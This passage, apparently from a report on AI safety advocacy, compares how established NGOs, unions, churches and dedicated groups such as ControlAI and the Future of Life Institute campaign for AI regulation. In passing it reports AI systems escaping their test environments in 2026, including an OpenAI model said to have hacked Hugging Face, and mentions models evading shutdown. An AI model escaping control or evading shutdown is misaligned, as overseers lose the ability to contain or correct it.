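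In their 2023 statement, the Elders called for a country to request, through the UN General Assembly, a treaty creating an international AI safety agency. Their models were the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Yet they did not add AI to their strategy. On February 2, 2024, Ireland still predicted that the four existing priorities would probably stay the same, though she added that a review the following year could make major changes.

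The open letter with the Future of Life Institute came out 13 days later. It isn't clear which organization approached the other. The letter covered the climate crisis, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so The Elders could work with an AI group without appearing to have become one. More than 150 leaders and experts signed at first, and the total eventually reached nearly 4,000. The Future of Life Institute also used its press contacts to place articles and secure interviews for The Elders. Its president, Max Tegmark, co-wrote a Le Monde article with Mary Robinson, then chair of The Elders, and gave a keynote at their event in New York that September.

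The letter launched a one-year project on existential threats. The Elders' *Annual Review 2024* (2025) puts the project's cost at £1.096 million, or 28% of the group's spending that year. About half of the money, £554,000, came from grants restricted to that purpose. The Elders commissioned a poll of 10,000 people in five countries and made videos with outside experts, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

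The Future of Life Institute's notice *The Elders* (2025) records a recommended grant of $294,160 for this work. If The Elders spent all of it in 2024, the grant covered roughly a fifth of the cost, at about $1.28 to the pound. The budget also covered three other threats, so the grant would be worse value for money than that share suggests for a funder who wanted former presidents to talk about AI.

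The grant paid for a project that ended on schedule in December 2024, two months after The Elders (2024) urged world leaders to treat AI safety "with the utmost seriousness". The accounts in The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* (2026) show no spending on it for 2025. The Elders continued to work on AI mainly within their existing programs. For example, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, signed a statement on the risk that someone could use AI to engineer a pathogen.

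The Elders reconsidered AI when they reviewed their strategy. In July 2025, four members and a group of outside experts met in Morocco to discuss whether the strategy still suited a changing world. In October, the board decided to add a program on AI, partly because The Elders had already done some work on it. So the 2024 project probably did help, by giving the members experience with a subject they had once felt unqualified to take on. Anyone who read Ireland's interview would have known about the review more than a year in advance and could have prepared for it.

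The program that emerged is broader than the 2023 statement. In *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), The Elders and a group of outside experts wrote that AI safety "must be broadened" to cover social, political and economic effects. They no longer used the word "existential" there. The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the program's aims, does use the word, but about AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons. The aims include work toward a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and a global body that sets norms, but no moratorium.

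The Elders have kept working with the Future of Life Institute. Together they made a podcast, The Elders' *ProHuman*, with the magazine Foreign Policy, and one episode discusses which uses and behaviors of AI governments should ban internationally. The Elders also have another funder for their AI work, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. An advocate who wanted respected former leaders to press governments on AI has succeeded here, but three and a half years after their first statement, The Elders are not campaigning for a halt.

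### Unions and California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. *SB 1047 our side of the story* includes a New York Times passage saying that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, got the idea at discussion evenings on AI in San Francisco. Much of the bill's detail and support came from three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action.

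SAG-AFTRA joined late, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the bill in September, while he was deciding whether to sign it. The National Organization for Women and another women's group, Fund Her, also wrote in support. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) published all three letters. It isn't clear whether the sponsors asked for the letters or the groups offered them.

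*Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reports that more than 120 actors and producers signed their own letter. The sponsors' list of supporters in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* also included the California Federation of Labor Unions and unions for service workers, food and retail workers, and ironworkers. Newsom vetoed the bill despite this support.

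SAG-AFTRA already had a mandate on AI. Its members had gone on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI to copy performers, and it had made two bills on digital replicas its own priority. Newsom signed both at the union's Los Angeles headquarters, according to SAG-AFTRA. The union's known contribution to SB 1047 was a letter. The letter may have carried some weight with a governor who had ties to Hollywood, but it counts only as a signature on the depth scale.

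The National Organization for Women seems to have followed the five steps more closely. During 2024 it worked with the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Encode on a campaign to ban deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women, so the subject was already within its mandate. The Future of Life Institute says this campaign played an "instrumental role" in supporting SB 1047. The institute has an interest in crediting its own campaign, but its account is plausible, because a women's group that has spent months working with AI specialists on deepfakes will probably listen when they ask it to support another bill.

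Pairing two bills can also help. On September 19 several organizations sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign both SB 1047 and a bill on transparency about the data companies use to train AI. This gave groups that cared mainly about training data a reason to support SB 1047 too. Pairing works well for collecting signatures before a deadline, but a signature on a joint letter is weaker evidence of what a group will do later, because the advocate can't tell which bill the group wanted.

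*Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial* describes a later campaign in which Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, and other union leaders asked for protection against AI that replaces or monitors workers. Supporting SB 1047 evidently didn't make catastrophic risk the federation's main concern about AI. Sponsors of a future safety bill could still ask for the federation's endorsement, and would have a better chance of getting staff time if the bill also protected workers who report dangers.

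### Churches

Evidence about outreach to churches is thinner. Some have signed joint declarations on AI, but we can learn little from a signature about who persuaded them or how long it took. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the US, adopted a resolution on AI and other emerging technologies. It is unclear whether any dedicated organization was involved. The resolution is a formal position, but it didn't commit the denomination to a staffed campaign on frontier AI.

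An advocate can approach a denomination's national policy office, its voting assembly or a local congregation. The policy office can sign a letter quickly if the church already has a relevant position, so it is the best place to start for a bill that comes to a vote this year. A vote by the assembly gives the issue more authority but can take much longer. The Southern Baptists vote on resolutions once a year, while the United Methodist Church's top lawmaking body normally meets every four years. A proposal needs a sponsor inside the church well before the submission deadline, and an advocate who misses it may have to wait until the next meeting. A congregation can host a discussion within a month, and its members can take a proposal to the wider church, but its own endorsement represents far fewer people.

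## Founding a dedicated organization: costs, time and results

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began approaching politicians there in December 2024, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that in September 2026 an MP introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. ControlAI took 21 months to get from its first approaches to the bill, while The Elders took about 29 months to get from a first statement on AI to approving a program. But ControlAI was already a year old when it began this outreach, and bills of this kind rarely become law.

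A founder can start campaigning without a board's permission, but has to find the staff, money and contacts that an established NGO already has. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, closed in 2025 after about two years because it ran out of money.

### The founder's decisions

The first decision is the group's legal form, because it determines who can give money and how much the group can lobby. A US founder usually chooses between two kinds of nonprofit, both named after sections of the tax code. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from their taxes, and foundations can fund it easily. In return, the charity has to limit its lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates for office. Under the spending test that many charities choose, it can use 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year for lobbying and a shrinking share of anything beyond that, up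 to $1 million in total.

A 501(c)(4) can lobby for its cause without that limit and can do some election work. But its donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations can't or won't give to it.

A charity can do a lot of work on public opinion despite its lobbying limit. A briefing on the dangers of AI usually doesn't count as lobbying if the speaker takes no position on specific legislation, and neither does a television ad that argues for AI safety rules in general. An ad that names a bill and asks viewers to call their senator does count, so a charity may have to hold back when a bill comes to a vote.

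The Future of Life Institute is a 501(c)(3) with a separate lobbying organization. According to its funding appeal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) in the US and a nonprofit without charitable status in the UK, so its donors can't deduct their gifts. A founder with a committed donor who doesn't need the deduction should probably start with a 501(c)(4). One who expects to apply to foundations should start with a charity and add a second organization when there is a bill to lobby for. Running both requires two boards, two sets of accounts and a record of how employees divide their time.

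The founder must then choose between hiring professionals and recruiting members. Professionals can begin meeting legislators within weeks, but the group has to pay them every month. Volunteers cost much less and show politicians that voters care. But they need organizers, and they may leave if the leaders change the group's demand. ControlAI has chosen something in between. In its appeal, it reports 180,000 email subscribers, about 2% of whom contact a lawmaker when asked, and about 2,000 supporters willing to give five minutes a week. These people don't fund ControlAI, because it isn't set up to take gifts below $100,000.

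A team of six at $150,000 each a year, including office and travel, would need $1.8 million for its first two years. One large donor can provide that quickly, and the founder can hire at once. Raising it from ten donors could take much of the founder's first year, but the group could then survive losing any one of them. A sensible compromise is to accept the large gift, hire only as many people as it will support for the full two years, and start looking for other donors in the first month.

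Some founders also turn down money. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to its *Finances* page. The policy excludes some of the richest potential donors interested in AI, but it allows the institute to criticize any AI company without risking its income.

The last decision is what to demand. Since the end of 2024, ControlAI has campaigned only on extinction risk from superintelligence. Its leaders think that people who merely dislike AI will settle for weak policies. Felix de Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any concern about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. This lets PauseAI US recruit from a much larger population, but someone who joined because of job losses may lose interest once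 a government offers help for displaced workers.

A more drastic demand also attracts fewer allies. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence in September 2026, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them but called for "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The Center for AI Policy tried to avoid this problem by writing a model law requiring licenses for advanced AI while also promoting smaller measures each year, such as protecting whistleblowers. A congressional office that would never sponsor licensing could still work with the group on the smaller measures, but a small staff had to develop and defend both sets of demands.

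### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is unusually rich for a campaigning group. Elon Musk provided seed funding for its first research grants soon after it was founded. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a large unconditional gift, part of which serves as an endowment.

The institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. It granted $26.7 million of the 2025 total to other charitable organizations and spent the other $19.5 million on its own work, including $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5.0 million on payroll.

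The Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit that has the institute's executive director on its board, gave the institute $45.2 million in 2025, or 99% of its revenue. Relying on one donor would be a serious weakness for most groups, because the donor could change their mind, but the foundation's own donors have already given up control of this money. The institute spent nothing on fundraising that year. The money could still run out. The foundation held $147.7 million in 2022, according to tax data on Siviq, which would cover just over three years of grants at the 2025 rate without investment gains or new gifts. Its balance today may be quite different.

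In February 2026 the institute launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation with a budget of up to $8 million, according to Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026). It started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what’s human* (2026). In September the institute brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for a one-day assembly.

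Few founders can copy any of this, and a new group is more likely to deal with the institute as a grant applicant. The record is still useful to a funder because it includes a large, well-documented advertising budget. If nobody can connect the ads to a vote in those five states after a year or two, that would be a reason to doubt that a smaller group should buy television time.

### ControlAI

ControlAI ran three campaigns between October 2023 and the middle of 2024, including one against deepfakes. It then dropped its other subjects and adopted a method that it compares to a sales funnel in its appeal. Staff contact a legislator, explain extinction risk at a meeting, and ask the legislator to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and act in parliament. ControlAI counts how many people reach each step, so a new employee can see where the process is failing.

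ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom briefed British politicians. By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters went on to sign.

ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026). It has since briefed more than 400, and it lists more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. In the US, where legislators are harder to meet, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress in five months with about one employee.

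The Canadian work is ControlAI's main evidence that others could repeat its results. A single employee, Samuel Buteau, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliamentary committees then held hearings on AI risk. But according to ControlAI, Buteau had worked in AI research for more than ten years, including at Yoshua Bengio's institute in Quebec. Legislators may well have agreed to meet him for that reason. A better test of the method would be how many meetings a new graduate could get.

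ControlAI has also paid video creators to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. A new group with no audience can apparently get much more attention by paying someone who has one. But views are an even weaker result than signatures, because most viewers will never contact a politician.

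lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declared this as a conflict of interest. Their ranking also depends on counting all politicians together. The comparison changes if it includes only MPs, who vote on bills in the elected chamber. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were MPs.

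| Campaign | MPs in support | Time | MPs per year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, for binding AI regulation | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 | No law so far |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 | No law so far |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 months | 87 | Referendum in 2016 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

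By this measure ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It had a harder start, because few MPs had heard of superintelligence, while climate change and Europe were familiar subjects with organized supporters. The Big Ask's 412 MPs had only signed a parliamentary motion, which takes little commitment. But the Big Ask also had a coalition of more than 100 NGOs, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Of the campaigns in the table, it most clearly produced a law, and it relied on established groups to do so.

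ControlAI's supporters have also agreed to less than the ban it wants. The British statement recognizes the risk of extinction and says that superintelligence would compromise security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation and doesn't mention a ban. A mild request was probably the right way to get the first hundred signatures, but it means the 125 politicians can't be counted as votes for a ban.

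Most of the people ControlAI meets can't change government policy on their own. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers are much easier to reach and can start a debate or propose an amendment, but the government usually decides whether a bill gets enough time to pass.

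### PauseAI, PauseAI US and the San Francisco protests

PauseAI and its US counterpart have done less parliamentary work and more street campaigning. By 2025 PauseAI US had more than 15 local groups, which hold information sessions and help people contact their representatives. It had also held more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. This is a respectable number for a group that relies so much on volunteers, but it doesn't show whether the meetings changed what any policymaker did.

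Turnout at protests was low for years. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said that its protests are often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, had been frustrated by a short, sparsely attended PauseAI protest. He later organized Stop the AI Race, a separate protest group.

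On March 21, 2026, Stop the AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It asked each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier AI development if every other major lab did the same. The group's registration page lists 189 people as having attended, while *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" outside Anthropic. The online count may include people who stayed home, and the reporter may have missed people who joined after the first stop. Futurism reported Trazzi's claim that the march, which seems to have drawn fewer than 200 people, was the biggest AI safety protest in US history up to then.

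The group marched again on July 11. The writer Robin Sloan joined because of the specific demand, and wouldn't have gone to a march against AI in general (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). This is one person's reason, but it suggests a precise demand can attract people who would avoid a broader protest.

Turnout at later rallies has varied widely. PauseAI's rally on November 21 drew about 1,000 people, roughly five times the registered attendance in March. A rally of that size is large for this movement but small for a national campaign. The London march on December 5 drew hundreds. Irreplaceable's October walkout brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI's San Francisco office, despite its 22 partners. Support from established groups evidently doesn't guarantee a large turnout, and a dedicated group can sometimes draw more people on its own.

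It's hard to say what the marches changed. In January 2026, four months after protesters outside Google DeepMind asked for a conditional pause, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said he would be open to one. He may have been responding to them or may already have held that view. Later that year, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives called for government intervention, Stop the AI Race planned a march to City Hall to ask San Francisco to enforce a pause within the city, according to *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*. A small group can change its target within days, whereas a union would probably need several meetings. But a quick change isn't necessarily a good one, since a city government has little power over a worldwide industry.

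### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy worked much as ControlAI does, but mainly with congressional staff. In two years it held more than 406 meetings with them, and its eight briefings reached more than 150 staffers. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, and it publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. It then closed because it couldn't raise enough money.

Its former staff have given several reasons. The center had hired too quickly, which put some people in unsuitable jobs and left the team short of technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two of the founding team left early. A funder who saw these problems could reasonably have decided to support another organization.

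One former employee also blamed the way funders treat advocacy. The employee said many set a very high standard for it because a bad campaign can make an issue partisan or lead to a flawed law, while bad research usually just wastes money. Most major funders also employ far more researchers than experienced advocates, so they may find research easier to judge. The employee was 90% confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of all AI safety spending. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million a year out of $800 million. These estimates are very rough, since many grants are private and the plausible total ranged from $400 million to $2 billion.

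The center was a 501(c)(4), which made fundraising even harder because several of the large funders in the field don't support those at all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it more than once, but the center couldn't easily find other money when it needed more. Anyone who wants to start a similar group should find out which funders can legally and practically support it before filing the papers.

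The center's closure suggests that 400 meetings won't persuade a funder to renew a grant, because the funder will want to know what came of them. It is not good evidence that lobbying Congress on frontier AI doesn't work, since two years is a short time for federal legislation and ControlAI has since had little trouble getting meetings there.

### How far a group can take credit for a law

A group produces outputs, such as meetings, signatures and protests, through its own work, while outcomes, such as votes and laws, depend on many other people. A group's claim to an outcome is strongest if it wrote the text and weakest if it only welcomed the result. The strength of these claims varies across the measures below.

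| Measure | Known contribution | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK amendment on shutting down AI in an emergency, March 2026 | ControlAI helped draft it | 11 MPs co-sponsored it; the Commons had not considered it by early May |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, September 2026 | ControlAI drafted it | Introduced; the government won't support it |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | The sponsors' announcement credits no advocacy group | Unveiled |
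| US AI Kill Switch Act | ControlAI supported it, and the sponsors quoted a Future of Life Institute employee | Introduced |
| California's SB 53 | Secure AI Project, a small policy group, co-sponsored it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Secure AI Project worked closely with its authors | Takes effect in January 2027 |

ControlAI deserves most of the credit for the text of the British bill. Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced it, was already a supporter and had proposed the March amendment, so the link between briefing and bill is easy to trace. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. If ministers introduce them, ControlAI could claim part of the credit, but July's escape of an OpenAI model and other incidents would explain them equally well.

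The proposed American ban is harder to attribute. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors justified it by pointing to AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and to the companies' unkept promises to pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill and that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Sanders announced the bill on September 3 and spoke at the Future of Life Institute's assembly on September 15, so the assembly can't have been the cause. Years of public campaigning by dedicated groups may have made such a bill easier to imagine, but nobody can measure that with much confidence.

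Only the last two measures in the table are laws. Both are about disclosure, and neither stops anyone from building a more powerful system. Secure AI Project can't take sole credit for either. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already carried SB 1047, and Governor Newsom had commissioned an expert report on the subject after vetoing that bill. Still, this small specialist group has helped pass transparency laws in two large states, while no dedicated organization has yet won a pause or a ban anywhere. Part of the reason is surely that transparency is much easier to ask for.

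Making politicians more aware of powerful AI can also lead them to pursue it. A reader of ControlAI's appeal objected that warnings about powerful AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments might likewise respond by racing to build it. ControlAI replied that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favor caution once those people understand the danger. President Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026 is a reason to doubt this. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to stay ahead of China. There's no sign that any campaigner gave him the idea, but he clearly knew about superintelligence and wanted his country to have it. A group that briefs legislators should therefore check what the legislators want to do afterward, as well as whether they remember the briefing.

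### Research on new groups in crowded fields

*Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries* (2008), by Sarah Soule and Brayden King, offers evidence on a new group's chances of survival. Soule and King examined organizations in the US peace, women's and environmental movements between 1960 and 1986. They used newspaper reports of protests to record each organization's goals and tactics, then tested how competition affected specialization and how specialization affected survival.

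They found that groups facing more competition specialized more, in both their goals and their tactics. Specialized groups were less likely to survive, except in movements where a few large organizations dominated. The usual explanation for the exception is that large organizations seek the broadest possible support and leave small niches for specialists.

ControlAI, with one demand and one main method, is a specialist in the study's sense. The study's result is good news for ControlAI only if a few organizations dominate campaigning on frontier AI. They probably do in terms of money, since the Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 and many grassroots groups have very little. But the institute works on much the same issue as ControlAI, so it doesn't leave the kind of niche that a large environmental organization might leave for a group that protects one river. The study also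 relied on reported protests, so it may be weak evidence about groups that mostly hold private meetings.

In *Crowded Out* (2025), Sarah Bush and Jennifer Hadden argue that as international NGOs became more numerous, competition for money and attention made it harder to found new ones and pushed existing ones to specialize. They mostly studied NGOs in established fields such as development, human rights and the environment, where donors had many similar groups to choose from.

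Campaigning on frontier AI is younger, and a new group can still help the others by making the subject seem normal. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, says that each lawmaker who supports its campaign makes the next one slightly easier to persuade, and that support in Britain helped it in Canada and Germany. But if only a handful of donors will support lobbying for strict AI laws, there may be no room for a fifth lobbying group in Washington, even while Nairobi or Delhi has almost none. A founder should count the groups that would ask the same donors for money to approach the same legislators, rather than all the organizations working on AI.

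### Warning signs for founders and funders

Dependence on one funder is most dangerous when the money arrives a year at a time. The Future of Life Institute can plan around its single large source because a related foundation already holds the money. A new group that relies on one person's continued giving should ask for two years' funding in advance, or at least a written promise of several months' notice before funding ends. It should stop hiring if it has less than six months' spending in reserve and no likely second donor.

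A new group can get politicians to sign a statement without a mass membership. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By contrast, about half of the new politicians its staff briefed signed. A new group will need many members later, when a company threatens to spend money against a politician who votes for a bill the group supports, and it should begin recruiting before then. A founder who relies on professionals should at least know how many active supporters live in each important legislator's district.

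Activity without effect on policy is the hardest sign to interpret. After two years, a funder can ask a group to name one bill it changed, one vote it moved, or one official who will confirm that its work made a difference. If the group can only offer totals of meetings and views, the funder should suspect that the method isn't working. But lobbying is valuable partly because the group is there when events make politicians want to act. The Center for AI Policy had been closed for about a year when AI systems began escaping their test environments in the summer of 2026, and its contacts in Congress were no longer much use. A funder who likes a group's staff but sees no results could pay for two or three people to maintain its relationships, and offer more money when a legislator asks for draft legislation.

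## Being believed: which messenger is credible to whom

Conservatives and liberals can react differently to the same messenger. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played focus groups a script on AI risk that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering.

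The groups were small, and Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Still, a campaigner speaking to conservatives has good reason to describe what an AI system did rather than quote the people who sell it.

### Trust in companies, governments and scientists

Most Americans distrust the government to regulate AI, and most also distrust the companies that build it. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). When Bentley University and Gallup asked, "Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly?", 31% said they didn't trust businesses at all, according to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*. That question covers a bank with a chatbot as well as OpenAI, so it's weaker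 evidence about frontier AI.

Campaigners should be careful about portraying government officials as hopeless, because the distrust this encourages may weaken support for the regulation they want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of US survey data, found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support it. These are only correlations, so they don't establish that distrust of government reduces support.

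Scientists aren't automatically credible messengers on AI either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had less trust in AI scientists than in climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was concern that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. Researchers who warn about those consequences may be trusted more, but a result for AI scientists as a group doesn't show whether they are.

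A nationally representative survey of US adults found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that Republicans and Democrats differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the partisan gap in trust in scientists is far wider than it was before the COVID-19 pandemic. A campaign that always sends a professor could therefore meet partisan distrust of the messenger, even though AI itself is not a partisan issue.

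For a treaty campaign, trust abroad matters too. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the US and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A European minister may be a better public face for a treaty than an American one.

General surveys of trust in charities are less useful. Independent Sector's *Trust in Nonprofits and Philanthropy* (2026) asked Americans whether nonprofits, large businesses and the federal government were easing the country's divisions. If someone answers with a food bank in mind, that tells us little about whether they would believe Amnesty International on superintelligence. A campaign choosing between a bishop and a union president should name both to its own audience and ask whether people would believe each of them on AI.

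### Experiments that change the messenger

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messengers directly in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 US participants to read about AI's environmental benefits, read about its environmental harms, or read nothing. The text named either a scientist or a news outlet as its source.

On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about costs lowered people's rating of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The text about benefits raised the rating by about 20 points from either messenger. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating, in which four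 kinds of messenger did about equally well but how the message was framed had a substantial effect.

Hedrih (2026) describes a similar result in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*. More than 1,500 Americans read policy messages, on subjects such as paying college athletes, that were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. The messages shifted views by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no difference, though most participants believed them.

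A campaign's choice of messenger may still matter. In the environmental experiment, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific authority. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. For example, a union president might persuade Democrats and put off Republicans by the same amount, and the overall effect would be zero.

The bigger problem is that participants in these experiments read whatever the researchers give them. Outside them, people choose what to read and legislators choose whom to meet, and the messenger probably matters most when they make those choices. ControlAI's employee in Canada, for example, may have gotten his meetings because of his background in AI research. A teacher may open an email from her union but delete the same email from a group she has never heard of.

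A more useful experiment would attribute the same short warning about frontier AI to an AI scientist, a union leader, a pastor, a former company employee or a dedicated organization. It would record each participant's party and let them choose whether to read more. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for experiments on AI messages, argues that advocates lack evidence on which strategies work. Campaigners can't just borrow the answer from climate change, because the plan for a *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how to build such trust.

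### What each kind of group brings

Dedicated organizations can recruit famous scientists and spend all their time on one subject. An official drafting a rule can call them with a technical question and get an answer that day. Hundreds of professors signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. But Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, attribute much of its press coverage to the signatures of the leading AI companies' chief executives. Those executives' warnings did little to persuade the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups.

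Dedicated organizations also face suspicion over their donors. Campos and Schiff describe a field that depends on a few wealthy people and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Two of its most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump say safety groups promote regulation that would favor Anthropic.

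People who share the groups' concerns have a different complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. So two legislators can look at the same donors and disagree about whether a group opposes the industry or favors it.

Testing messages can also damage a group's credibility. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, instead of extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, said he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever turns it against AI. His objection is reasonable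 if a dedicated group talks about jobs only because extinction tested badly.

A union doesn't have this problem, because it really does exist to protect jobs. Established groups also have a record that people can check, and members who vote. But many have no one who can explain how a model might evade a shutdown command, and a legislator who asks and gets a poor answer may not consult them again. Some are also associated with a political party. US unions mostly endorse Democrats, so a Republican may dismiss a union's warning about AI as familiar partisan politics.

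Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee that someone can judge an audience. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of British technology professionals could identify more than half of the arguments that best persuaded the public or politicians, and that senior professionals did worse. An established group can help judge what will persuade its members, since its staff talk to them every week. The forum post *Messages, frames, and messengers* proposes an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a group that trains trusted people to talk about climate change. Such training could give a teacher or pastor enough technical knowledge to answer the obvious questions.

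Former company employees have their own kind of credibility, at least with journalists. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said the industry was "gambling with our lives", CNN interviewed him. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, but found that Coxon's departure had an unusual effect. A commentary in the conservative Daily Wire, *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026), dismissed him as "this random guy".

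Introducing the subject with Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, could backfire with NGOs that work on AI's present harms, though many campaigners would do it. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the sociologist Alex Hanna described people like them as having "gotten lost in the sauce". Some critics also fault Hinton, who left Google with a public warning in 2023, for not having reacted similarly when the company pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had written about the problems of large language models.

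The suggestions below are judgments based on this evidence, and a campaign should revise them after its first few meetings.

| Audience | Try first | Avoid leading with |
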